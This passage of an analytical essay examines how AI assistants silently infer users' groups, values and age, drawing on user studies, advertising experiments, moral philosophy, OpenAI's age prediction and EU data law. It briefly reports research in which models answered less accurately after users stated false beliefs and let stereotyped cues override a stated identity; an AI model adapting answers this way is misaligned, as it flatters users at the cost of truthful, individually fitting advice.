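The two figures come from different questions, though. The first was a yes-or-no question, "Will you use this memory feature in your ChatGPT usage?" The last was "Would you like to see instructions for turning off this personalization feature?" People could ask for the instructions, say they already knew how and would do it themselves, or say they preferred to keep personalization on. Two of the three answers meant turning it off, and the wording made that seem the normal choice.

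Near the beginning of the questionnaire, people read that it would later guide them through turning memory off, which prepared them for this choice. Everyone also had to have memory on during the study, so some people may have just been returning to their usual setting.

There was no comparison group that asked the same 13 questions without personalization, so the fall could be due to the personalized answers, the wording, boredom, or participants' unease at having just been asked to give researchers a copy of their memories. The researchers also don't report whether people really changed their settings.

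The fall does show that the 91% was not a firm preference. Some of the change is hard to attribute to wording alone, since 26% of ChatGPT users and 33% of Gemini users asked to see the instructions, which were long and optional. In the separate survey, more than half of respondents said they would turn on personalization based on chat history. The same team found that about a quarter of people, more than half or nearly all accept such personalization, depending on how and when the team asked. A company shouldn't treat any one of those figures as its users' considered view.

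People's willingness to share their memories was just as changeable. Among ChatGPT users with stored memories, 21% gave the researchers a copy for nothing, but 44% did so when offered an extra $0.40. Yet when asked whether they planned to remove any memories, for privacy or other reasons, 23% said yes and another 36% said maybe. Many people seem to care what the assistant keeps, but not enough to turn down a small reward, and convenience may sway them in the same way.

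### Curiosity about one's own inferences

Monteiro and colleagues got a much more positive response. They asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to upload their chat histories to the software described earlier, which also links each inference to the messages behind it. After browsing the results, each participant rated about 12 inferences, for a total of 215. Participants chose half of these themselves, and the software selected the other half from those it classified as especially sensitive.

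Participants' comfort averaged 4.0 on a five-point scale. After seeing the inferences, they rated themselves 4.3 for feeling interested and 1.7 for feeling upset. One participant compared the tool to a journal that revealed patterns they would have missed in the chat logs. Participants considered 77% of the inferences accurate.

Even so, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference, most often because it was wrong. The software treated details from a job advertisement as facts about the person who had pasted it in, and a single request as evidence of a lasting habit. Participants rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable.

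Another 15 inferences were accurate but made people uncomfortable. One concerned legal records and gender identity, which the participant considered a risky subject in the current political climate. People also saw no use for 23 accurate inferences. For example, someone who used ChatGPT mainly for work didn't think it needed to remember anything about family.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprised by them. Intrusive inferences had an average comfort rating of 3.2 when they were unsurprising and 1.7 when they were surprising. These averages cover only 12 and 23 inferences, respectively, and they don't prove that a warning would have helped. But they suggest that silent inference makes people less comfortable even when the guess is right, because people who don't know that a system makes inferences are more likely to be startled by one.

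Participants also cared about who would use an inference. Their average comfort was 3.8 when ChatGPT used it to improve later conversations, 2.6 when advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.3 when outside tools used it to act on the user's behalf. Several reasoned that they had chosen to deal with OpenAI but not with the others. OpenAI has already introduced ads based on the content of conversations.

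The study had few participants, and they were unusually familiar with AI. People who would hate software examining their chats presumably didn't volunteer. A research tool made the inferences, so ChatGPT may not have made the same ones. Participants also did not see the inferences affect any answers.

### How both results can be right

Wang and colleagues found that three-quarters of ChatGPT users wanted personalization off, but Monteiro and colleagues found that people were mostly comfortable with what a system could infer about them. The results differ partly because Wang and colleagues offered a single switch, while Monteiro and colleagues asked about inferences one at a time.

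At least 37 of the 215 inferences, or 17%, made people uncomfortable. If each inference independently had that chance, 90% of people would be uncomfortable with at least one of the 12 they rated. The actual figure was 78%, presumably because some people are more easily bothered than others. Most people can therefore have a reason to turn the whole system off even when five out of six inferences are comfortable. A real profile may contain far more than 12 entries, although a smaller share of them would be sensitive.

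The participants also received different things. Monteiro and colleagues gave people a detailed description of themselves and the evidence for it. People in the field study mostly received lists of restaurants, credit cards and college majors, without being shown which facts about them had shaped the lists. These lists gave them less reason to think personalization was worth having. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, people were more comfortable with inferences they considered more useful.

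The participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were curious about the software's inferences, but they knew it was making guesses, could read each guess and could trace it back to their own messages. Their generally positive response supports showing people what a system has inferred, but it is not evidence that they would accept the same inferences made silently.

### When disclosure puts people off

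Advertising research suggests why a company might prefer to stay silent. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019), Kim, Barasz and John published experiments on telling people how a company had chosen an ad for them. They first asked 149 people how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that Facebook should use each of 30 ways of targeting ads. Agreement averaged 4.1 for using information people had stated and 3.1 for using inferred information. It averaged 4.6 for using information from the same site and 3.1 for using information from other websites.

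In a later experiment, 348 people filled in a short shopper profile and then saw the same ad for an online art gallery, but the explanation beside the ad varied.

| Explanation beside the ad | Average interest in the gallery, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.96 |
| Based on information "that you stated about you" | 3.10 |
| Based on information "that we inferred about you" | 2.52 |

Telling people that the company had used inferences reduced their interest, but telling them it had used their own statements made no significant difference. In a separate test, people expected ads based on inferences to suit them about as well as ads based on statements, so doubts about accuracy probably don't explain the drop. The researchers attribute the drop to privacy concerns, because people who read that the company had inferred something about them gave privacy more weight relative to personalization.

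People who saw no explanation were about as interested as those who read that the ad used their own statements. Their interest therefore didn't mean that they would have accepted inference if they had known about it. In further experiments, including two on a loyalty program's website, Kim and colleagues found that revealing an acceptable practice could make ads more effective if people trusted the site. A company that cared only about sales would therefore disclose when it had used people's statements and say nothing about its inferences.

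The same penalty may not apply to an assistant's answers, which are supposed to serve the user rather than a seller. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were much less wary of inferences that improved their conversations. The explanation beside the gallery ad also didn't reveal what the company had inferred or let anyone correct it. Users might respond better to a message that does both, such as "I've assumed you want vegetarian recipes, but tell me if that's wrong."

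Some evidence comes from chatbots, but it also concerns ads. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes research by Tang and colleagues (not the team behind *WikiPersonas*) on personalized ads placed in a chatbot's answers. People often failed to notice unlabeled ads. When the chatbot disclosed the ads, people trusted it less and found the ads more intrusive. They may have been reacting to the advertising rather than to any inference about them. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, openly mentioning something about the user made little difference to ratings, but the raters were judging answers written for strangers.

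A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Users would ask an assistant for advice and get the same personalized answer with either no explanation, a note that it used what they had said, or a note that it used what the assistant had inferred. About 180 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one for the gallery ad. A fourth version could show users the inference and let them correct it, to test whether that control removes the drop.

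The best evidence on how people react to personalization over several days comes from Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you*, which has the comparison group that the field study lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 992 people to discuss their relationships for five days with one of three chatbots. One had no information about them beyond the current conversation, while the other two drew on past conversations or a questionnaire.

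People noticed the personalization, but they did not find the personalized chatbots significantly creepier or regret sharing information with them significantly more. This was true even of the questionnaire group, although the researchers had presented the questionnaire as an eligibility check. But after the first conversation, people with either personalized chatbot said they were less likely to follow its advice. Knowledge about the user can't fully explain this, because the chatbot that relied on earlier conversations didn't have any yet. The researchers suggest that its instructions on how to personalize may have been responsible.

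These results are some evidence that people don't dislike personalization in itself. But the trial covered only information users had stated, so it doesn't show how people would react to inferences.

It also found that the number of personal details people revealed grew faster with the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations than with the one that didn't. Participants may not have noticed this, as they did not describe their conversations as any more intimate. The difference was small, and the researchers treat it as exploratory. If it holds in ordinary use, people who get used to an assistant with a memory will gradually give it more information to draw inferences from, without deciding to.

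## Whether group inference is legitimate when users are not told

An assistant could infer its users' groups accurately and please most of them, and still wrong them by not telling them. Users' reactions can't settle whether the silence wrongs them, partly because many don't know about the inference. The question is also narrower than whether assistants should adapt to groups. Someone can welcome adapted answers and object only to the silence, and several arguments for silence support only adaptation.

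### Consent, benefit, triviality and nuisance

The simplest defense is that people consent by using the product, which holds only if they know roughly what they are accepting and can refuse it without giving up everything else. Most of the ChatGPT users Wang and colleagues surveyed had not known that its memory existed. Those who do know can turn memory off, but no setting stops a model from reacting to cues in the current chat. Implied consent works best for things anyone would expect, such as getting a reply in the language they wrote in.

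Another defense is that users benefit. In the worked example, silently fitting answers to the likelier group beat the generic answer on average, but that average combines 120 people who gained with 60 who got the wrong advice and never agreed to the risk. More importantly, a benefit can justify adapting an answer, but it justifies silence only if telling people would spoil the benefit. Occasionally it would. For example, saying "I have softened my tone because you seem to be grieving" is worse than simply using a softer tone. However, a line explaining why advice starts from family duty does not make the advice less helpful.

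Many inferences also seem too trivial to mention, but that depends on how they are used. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) begins with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests that the answer is brown, while "colour" would suggest a black and white ball. Hardly anyone would want a notice about that. But the same spelling would matter much more if it changed an answer about whether the user should forgive a brother. Small inferences can also accumulate into a long profile.

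Notices are also a nuisance because each one takes attention, and people stop reading them when they appear under everything, as they have with cookie banners. This is a good reason to have few notices, but not to have none. An attentive listener doesn't announce each adjustment either, but can usually explain one honestly when asked. Language models often can't, as the earlier experiments with direct questions about race showed, so users who aren't notified can't rely on asking to find out.

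### Influence that the user can't see

The best-known objection to hidden influence comes from the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019). They distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which offers reasons a person can weigh, and from coercion, which openly removes options. Manipulation, on their account, is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, and the target can't resist it because they don't know it is happening.

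Most silent inference doesn't meet that definition. An assistant that explains a diagnosis in simpler words isn't exploiting a weakness, and people never notice most of the influences on them, such as the order of a menu or an editor's choice of headline. But an assistant that inferred that a user was lonely and then recommended a paid upgrade would fit the definition well.

A weaker form of the objection covers more cases, because users can lose out even when nobody intends to steer them. If the woman who wants advice based on individual choice gets advice based on duty and doesn't know why, she will probably read it as the assistant's view of her situation rather than a guess about people who write as she does. She may even conclude that her own inclination is odd. If she had known about the guess, she could have discounted the advice or asked for something else.

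One test is whether the influence would work as well if the user knew about it. A simpler explanation of a diagnosis is just as useful to a patient who knows why it is simple. The online gallery's advertisement failed this test, since people lost interest when they read that the company had inferred something about them.

### Information that leaves its setting

Nissenbaum's own theory of privacy, contextual integrity, supports a different objection. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to an employer.

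Suppose a user asks about migraine tablets and mentions that he is fasting for Ramadan. He wants the assistant to use that fact to suggest when to take them. If the assistant uses it a week later to decide how to advise him on his cousin's marriage, that use falls outside the terms on which he gave the information, even though the same company still holds it.

The theory is harder to apply to assistants than to doctors. People use the same chat window for medical questions, schoolwork, office work and personal confessions, and they have had only a few years to form expectations about it. An inferred trait also never passed from the user to the company in the ordinary sense, because the system produced it. Defenders of the theory can reply that an employer who deduces that an employee is pregnant can do as much harm as one who reads it in her medical file.

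The theory is clearer about cases where information reaches a new recipient. Monteiro and colleagues' participants made much the same distinction and were far less comfortable with advertisers using an inference than with ChatGPT using it. Besides disclosure, the theory also suggests keeping information from different settings separate. OpenAI offers something like this in project-only memory, where chats in a project can draw on each other but not on chats outside it.

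### Judging a person by their group

Some philosophers think that guessing something about a person can wrong them, however the guess is used. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu considers someone who expects a diner to tip badly because of the diner's race. Basu argues that this belief can wrong the diner even if the statistics behind it are accurate, because people care about what others believe of them as well as how others treat them.

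Critics such as Georgi Gardiner reply that a belief that really fits the evidence wrongs nobody. On this view, the fault in such cases lies either in careless reasoning, such as treating an average as a fact about one person, or in what somebody does with the belief. Basu's argument is also hard to apply to software, because it isn't clear that a language model believes anything, and a user has less reason to feel hurt by a row of numbers than by a neighbor's opinion. A prose profile that a company stores and acts on for years is closer to a judgment, though.

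In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of how they have shaped their own life, and not belittling their ability to make their own choices. He doesn't object to generalizing as such, and his account applies whether or not a model has beliefs. An assistant may therefore use group statistics when it has nothing better, but it fails the user if it ignores what they have chosen. This is roughly what happened in experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, where stereotyped chats overrode a stated identity.

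Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that individual evidence is statistical too. A user's last ten choices predict the next one only because people in general tend to repeat themselves. So the difference between judging individuals and judging groups can't be that only one uses statistics. Eidelson's version of the distinction withstands this objection because it depends on whether the evidence reflects the person's own choices. It also gives an assistant a reason to ask that goes beyond accuracy. If a single question would reveal what a user has decided about her mother's care, an assistant that relies on her nationality ignores available evidence of her choice.

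### Three tests and three cases

Jin and colleagues suggest that developers judge each use of implicit personalization by three questions, drawn from three schools of moral philosophy. Does the adapted answer do more good than the unadapted one, for whom, and over what period? Does using the inferred trait break a law? Would people accept the practice after a wide public discussion, with users informed and asked for consent?

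The last question largely rules out silent inference, since a company that tells users nothing hasn't informed them. The question about law doesn't cover the other moral objections, because a company can obey every statute and still treat users merely as objects of study. Jin and colleagues don't explain what to do when the answers conflict. They recommend judging case by case and working toward guidelines for the whole field.

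Their three cases show how easily the judgment of whether group inference is legitimate can change. In the first, the researchers wrote 1,650 questions in both American and British wording. All seven models gave significantly different answers to the two versions, which the researchers count as desirable adaptation. That is right for questions about footballs and flags. But half the questions ask for opinions, including whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, and adjusting the answer to that question means inferring the user's values from their wording. The test also measured only whether the answers differed, not whether they suited the user.

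The second case concerned 518 essay questions for the GRE and TOEFL exams, which GPT-4 rewrote in African American English and in the English of second-language learners. Giving either group worse essays would clearly be unethical. Jin and colleagues conclude that only Alpaca, an early open model, wrote essays of different quality. Yet for five of the other six models, at least one comparison is also statistically significant by their own threshold, so their conclusion looks too generous. The direction of the difference varied between models. Some of the difference may come from the rewriting, which in one example dropped the instruction to give specific reasons.

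In the third case, the user first stated a true or false belief, such as that the earth is round or flat, and then asked about something else, such as whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4 answered correctly about 89% of the time after a true belief and 7 percentage points less often after a false one. Six of the seven other models were also less accurate after a false belief. Jin and colleagues describe this as good for the user's immediate satisfaction and bad for society. These models are old, but the moral point doesn't depend on them. Disclosure wouldn't make the practice legitimate, because nobody should get a less accurate answer about vaccines, even with a label explaining why.

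### Four degrees of disclosure

If the adaptation itself is acceptable, a company has options between silence and a notice under every answer. The table sets out four degrees of disclosure.

| Degree | Example | Objection it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | A help page explains that the assistant adapts to what it infers | That continued use isn't informed consent | Which answers changed, and how |
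| Explanation on request | The user opens a list of sources or asks what the assistant has assumed | Hidden influence, for users who already suspect it | Everyone who doesn't think to look |
| Label on the answer | "I've started from family duty because you mentioned your relatives" | Hidden influence on this answer | The system has already judged the user by a group |
| Guess put to the user | "Should I start from what your family expects or from what you want?" | Judgment by group, and use of information on new terms | The effort of answering |

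A general notice is the weakest form of disclosure, because it describes the product but not the particular answer a user is reading. It can still shape users' expectations, on which contextual integrity depends. But a notice can't make every use appropriate. For example, telling patients that a clinic sells their records doesn't make the sale a normal part of medicine.

An incomplete explanation can mislead the user who asks for it. ChatGPT's memory summary and Sources panel are both incomplete, so a user who checks them and finds nothing may be wrongly reassured. Unlike an explanation on request, a label reaches people who suspect nothing, while they can still discount the answer.

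Only the last degree lets the user's own word override the guess before the assistant acts on it. It works best when the question asks about the preference without mentioning the group. "Are you Nigerian?" is intrusive, and the assistant would still have to guess the user's views on family duty. "Where should I start?" avoids both problems. It also helps people who don't want the assistant to assume their ethnicity, since the question doesn't depend on it.

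### Stakes, sensitivity and profit

How much disclosure an inference needs depends partly on what a mistake would cost. Take a label that costs every reader c. If the guess is wrong with probability q, a share r of misjudged users object, and objecting saves each of them h, the label is worth showing when

q × r × h > c

Suppose c is 0.02, as in the earlier example of disclosed inference, and half of misjudged users object. If the guess about family duty is wrong a third of the time, the label is worth showing when objecting benefits a misjudged user by more than 0.12. The difference between fitting and unfitting advice was far larger than that. If spelling gives the wrong ball only 5% of the time, the benefit would have to exceed 0.8, which is implausibly large for a mistake the reader can spot at once. With medical advice, a mistake might do 10 units of harm on the same scale, so the label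 is worth showing even if the guess is wrong only 1% of the time.

This calculation counts only the harm done by wrong guesses. Sensitive traits such as religion, health or sexuality need separate treatment because correct guesses about them can also do harm. If a user has kept her religion out of a conversation, she gains little from a label showing that the assistant has inferred it. For these traits, the assistant should get permission before inferring anything, or ask about the preference without inferring the trait. Anthropic's default of not saving memories on such subjects until the user allows it follows the first approach.

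Who benefits from an inference affects how far users can trust the company's judgment. When the inference only improves an answer, the company and the user mostly want the same thing, and the user can reasonably leave small decisions to the company. When the company uses the inference to select an advertisement or a credit card that pays it commission, it can gain from a result that is worse for the user. Its opinion that the benefit outweighs the intrusion then deserves much less trust. A label would help, but users would see it only after the company had used the information, so they should be able to refuse beforehand.

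Few inferences require the user's permission. A system that infers a user's spelling, language or reading level needs to give a general notice at most. If it guesses at a user's values and the guess changes its advice, it should label the guess, or ask the user if a question would be quick. It must get permission before inferring a sensitive trait or profiting from an inference.

### What the companies' written rules say about assumptions

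OpenAI's rules address assumptions mainly as a source of mistaken actions. In the April 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* includes among the company's aims that models should understand the user's goals and "clarify assumptions and uncertain details".

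These passages concern what a user wants done, not what sort of person the user is. They still support asking about family duty, because the assistant in that example is uncertain about the user's goal. They give less guidance on when a model should mention an assumption it is confident about. The document also describes intended behavior, and OpenAI cautioned in the October 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully reflect it.

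Anthropic addresses hidden influence more directly in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. This is close to the test of whether an influence would survive the user's knowing about it. But this guidance applies to what the model does in conversation, and a model can't disclose an assumption it is unable to report.

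The companies differ more sharply on age. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults. Under its constitution, Claude should respond to signs that it is talking to a minor and lean toward age-appropriate answers, but avoid unfounded assumptions about age from indirect or inconclusive evidence. OpenAI admits teenagers and built a system to look for such indirect evidence. When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it gives them what its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) calls "a safer experience".

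### How ChatGPT predicts age

Age prediction is the hardest case for the view that users should confirm a guess before the system acts on it, because teenagers who want the adult version have a reason to lie.

OpenAI began rolling out its age prediction system on consumer plans in January 2026. The system estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18, and it can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up. In January, OpenAI listed these signals: the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The late November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user talks about. The system therefore uses people's conversations as well as their account details to place them in a group.

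Since August 18, 2026, users who say they are 13 to 17 or are judged to be minors have been placed in ChatGPT for Teens. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes the product as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of media.

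The teen version of ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Teens can't turn this filter off. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that ChatGPT is also not supposed to call itself a friend or imply that it has feelings, and that it reminds teenagers more often to take breaks. Teenagers see no advertisements. None of these changes is meant to satisfy the user's preferences, and many of the teenagers would presumably choose the adult version. This distinguishes age prediction from the other group inferences considered so far.

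OpenAI is fairly open about the result. When a new prediction moves an account from the adult version to the teen one, OpenAI emails the user and prompts them to verify their age, and anyone can look up their age category in the settings. But the company explains the signals only in general terms and doesn't mention telling users which ones led to their classification. It gives more warning before the teen protections end, notifying users and any linked parents about a week ahead, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

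### Appeals and errors

Adults can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, possibly both. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only the user's date of birth or estimated age. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

In January, OpenAI promised that people wrongly placed in the teen version would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. By late November, adults whose accounts had been moved out of the adult version could still verify at any time, but others had to check whether the option was available to them, and the mobile apps were temporarily showing it to people who couldn't use it. An adult whom the system had treated as a teenager from the start might therefore have no quick way to confirm their age.

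To appeal, an adult must also give a company they don't know a picture of their face or their passport, when the contested inference was based only on chat topics and hours of use. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had ended up in the teen version after the rollout and worried that getting out of it would invade their privacy. If they stay in the teen version, they lose only access, which is a reasonable option for someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets but a poor one for a novelist writing about violence.

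OpenAI has not published error rates on its help page, and the best available figure is second-hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal in March 2026, reported that the system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people. The system may have improved since then.

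No comparable figure exists for adults taken for minors, and even a low rate could affect many people. Suppose that ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, that 100 million of them are minors, and that the system correctly identifies 88 million of those minors. If it also misclassifies 1% of the 900 million adults, it puts 9 million adults in the teen version, where they make up about one in eleven users. At 5%, it puts 45 million adults there, or about one in three users. The adult error rates are invented, and the calculation does not account for the many teenagers who state their real age. But it shows why a company that defaults to the teen version when unsure needs to publish both error rates.

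An outside test in October 2026 found that the system missed strong evidence of a user's age. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that the institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually told the chatbot several times that they were 13. One reply began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing", but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

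The test doesn't yield an error rate, because the testers weren't a sample of real teenagers and a week provides little data for a system that looks at long-term patterns. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the institute's findings, saying much of the testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active. That objection applies more to the institute's complaints about alerts to parents than to accounts with no parent attached. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, and says it keeps editorial control.

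The reply about being 13 also shows that two parts of one product can be using different assumptions about the same user. The language model responded to the age given in the chat, while the system that assigns protections still treated the account as an adult's. A user who checked the age category in the settings would have seen only the adult classification.

### Whether protecting minors justifies silence

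Protecting minors is a good reason to infer age without asking. Asking users their age would miss the teenagers it was meant to find, and some of them could come to serious harm. The objection to judging people by their group is weaker for age than for race or religion, because everyone is a minor for a time and the law already treats minors as a class. An adult whom the system takes for a child because of her hobbies may feel insulted, but she can correct the mistake if she can appeal.

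Hiding the result is much harder to justify. Telling users that they are in the teen version doesn't release them from it, because leaving requires proof of age. Some teenagers who are told will borrow an older sibling's face or passport, so disclosure weakens the protection somewhat, but silence would do more harm. A 45-year-old woman wrongly placed in the teen version could ask about her daughter's eating disorder, get a filtered answer, and assume it was all ChatGPT had to offer. She would have no reason to appeal, because she wouldn't know she had been classified as a teenager.

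A company can still justify keeping its exact formula secret. If OpenAI published how much each topic or hour of use counted, teenagers could learn to avoid detection. But a company can tell users that it has classified them, and what general kinds of evidence it used, without showing them how to evade the system.

The system could also accept a user's claim to be a minor much more readily than a claim to be an adult, because teenagers gain something by claiming to be 18 while adults gain almost nothing by claiming to be 13. It would sometimes be wrong, since people write fiction and parents type for their children. Temporarily switching users who say they are minors to the teen version, with a message explaining why, would deal with most of those cases and would probably have caught the institute's testers.

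OpenAI's interests are mixed. It shows no advertisements to users it classes as minors, so it gives up revenue on each of them. But it also needs reliable age checks before it can offer erotic chats to adults, a plan it postponed indefinitely in March 2026. According to The Decoder, its chief executive had suggested that such chats would increase growth and revenue. OpenAI could earn more from wrongly classing a teenager as an adult than from wrongly classing an adult as a minor, which is a reason for outsiders to check its error rates.

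OpenAI also gives protection as its reason for an inference that users can't turn off. Turning off memory or personalization, or using a temporary chat, does not stop what OpenAI calls "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations". On its memory page, OpenAI doesn't define these situations or say whether users are told afterward.

Asking permission would defeat the purpose if the user were planning an attack, and a detailed warning might make a suicidal user say less. So there is a case for acting without consent in an emergency, and even for saying nothing at that moment. But someone who has turned memory off is likely to assume that ChatGPT no longer draws on earlier chats. A sentence beside the memory switch would correct that impression for many more people than a sentence on a help page. Once the danger has passed, OpenAI could tell the user what it did.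 If it can't do so safely, an outside auditor could check that the cases really were rare and high-risk, and that nothing learned in them was later used in ordinary answers.

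## What the law requires companies to disclose

In the EU, California and China, a company may usually tailor an answer to a user's inferred group without saying so in the answer. None of the three has a law that specifically requires companies to label such answers. Companies must still give users at least a general notice about such inferences, and users have some rights to see, correct or refuse what a company has stored. In the EU, inferring a trait such as religion generally requires the user's explicit consent.

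### What the GDPR gives every user

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their "personal preferences". An assistant that infers from someone's chats that they put family duty first, and records it, is therefore profiling them, even if the inference is wrong.

Under EU law, a company needs a legal basis for this profiling. It can get the user's consent, show that the profiling is necessary for the service the user signed up for, or rely on a legitimate interest that the user's own interests don't outweigh. It must also tell users why it uses their data, its legal basis for doing so, how long it keeps the data and what rights they have. Hiding the practice completely would be illegal, but the company can make these disclosures before the first chat, in a few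 paragraphs of a privacy policy that hardly anyone reads.

The GDPR also requires companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the person had a right to an explanation of how the system had used their data, though not necessarily to the algorithm. Advice about an ailing parent is not that kind of decision, so the company behind an assistant probably doesn't have to explain how it guessed a user's values.

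Users can learn more by using their right of access, which requires a company to give people a copy of the personal data it holds about them. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities advise companies to include the profile itself and "details of which segments the data subject has been placed into", which covers preference groups. Dash and colleagues' participants used this right to get their saved memories, and other users could try using it to get the parts of ChatGPT's profile that its summary leaves out. Companies can withhold some material to protect trade secrets or other people.

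Users can also have inaccurate data corrected, but a probability is hard to prove wrong. In the guidelines' example, a doctor's surgery's computer places a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease. The label can be statistically correct even if the patient never becomes ill, though the patient may add a statement to the record. Similarly, a note that a user is 67% likely to want advice based on duty may be accurate even if the user wants the opposite. Adding a statement would at least make the inferred profile partly declared.

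The right to refuse depends on the company's legal basis. Users can withdraw consent at any time. If the company relies on a legitimate interest, they can object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. If it relies on contractual necessity, users have no right to object. The right to object is absolute only for direct marketing, so a user can more easily stop a company from using an inferred group to target advertisements than from using it to shape answers.

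### When recipes reveal a religion

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, politics or religion, or that concerns their health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. For a chatbot, the most likely exception is explicit consent.

In case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether the legal protection for sensitive data also covers data that only suggests a sensitive trait. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of this online, including partners' names, which can indicate someone's sexual orientation. In August 2022, the court ruled that such data gets the same protection. The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, describes the ruling as a broad interpretation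 that covers any data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information".

Two later rulings went further. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that it doesn't matter whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even though the customer may be buying them for someone else.

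Suppose a user asks a chatbot for meals to break the Ramadan fast and for a halal substitute for gelatin. If the system records that the user is Muslim, Article 9 applies, even if the user is a Catholic cooking for a neighbor. If it records only "prefers halal recipes", Article 9 probably still applies, because anyone could infer a religion from that note. Asking for a recipe is not explicit consent to either record, or to using the user's religion in later advice about marriage. Anthropic's practice of asking before Claude saves memories on such subjects comes close to what Article 9 requires.

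A recipe request is a hard case because the chatbot has to process the revealing words to answer it, and users don't expect to be asked for consent first. Taken literally, the court's reasoning in the Meta ruling covers this processing too. Almost any long chat contains clues to a sensitive trait, so a rule that treats every clue as sensitive would be unworkable for a chatbot. A limit based on whether the company intends to infer the trait would be more practical, but it is difficult to reconcile with that ruling.

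### Recommender systems and the AI Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use to select or rank content, and how users can change them. Very large platforms and search engines must also offer a version of these systems that doesn't use profiling.

These rules mostly don't cover chatbots. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, which a private chat does not do. The rules apply more easily to chatbots built into social networks. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot in X, although mainly over sexualized images. ChatGPT's search feature may qualify as a search engine under the act. OpenAI reported that the feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025,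 above the 45 million at which the Commission can designate a service as very large. Designated services must undergo yearly independent audits, but the act's definition of a recommender system mentions only platforms, so it is debatable whether it covers a search engine's written answers.

The AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It does not require them to disclose what the system has assumed about a person. The act also requires notice when a system uses biometric data, such as a face or voice, to read people's emotions or sort them into categories. It bans using such data to infer someone's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation. This ban could cover a voice assistant that infers a speaker's ethnicity from their accent, but it would not cover a chatbot that infers it from typed dialect. According to the European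 Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the simplification measures that Parliament approved in June kept the law's main provisions.

### How far the GDPR reforms have come

A leaked November 2025 draft of the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would have reversed much of C-184/20. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, the draft kept enhanced protection only for data that directly revealed a sensitive trait. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, gave the example of a courier company that infers an employee is ill because their phone is at a health clinic every lunchtime. The draft would have removed special protection from that inference, and presumably from a religion inferred from recipes. The Commission deleted the change before publishing its official proposal, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

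The official proposal still contained changes that matter for inferred profiles. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that companies could refuse, delay or charge for access requests they considered abusive, and that automated decisions would go from prohibited with exceptions to permitted with conditions. Europe's data protection authorities argued in a February 2026 joint opinion, described in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, that requesting data for purposes other than data protection should not count toward a finding of abuse, an issue that affects researchers who study donated data.

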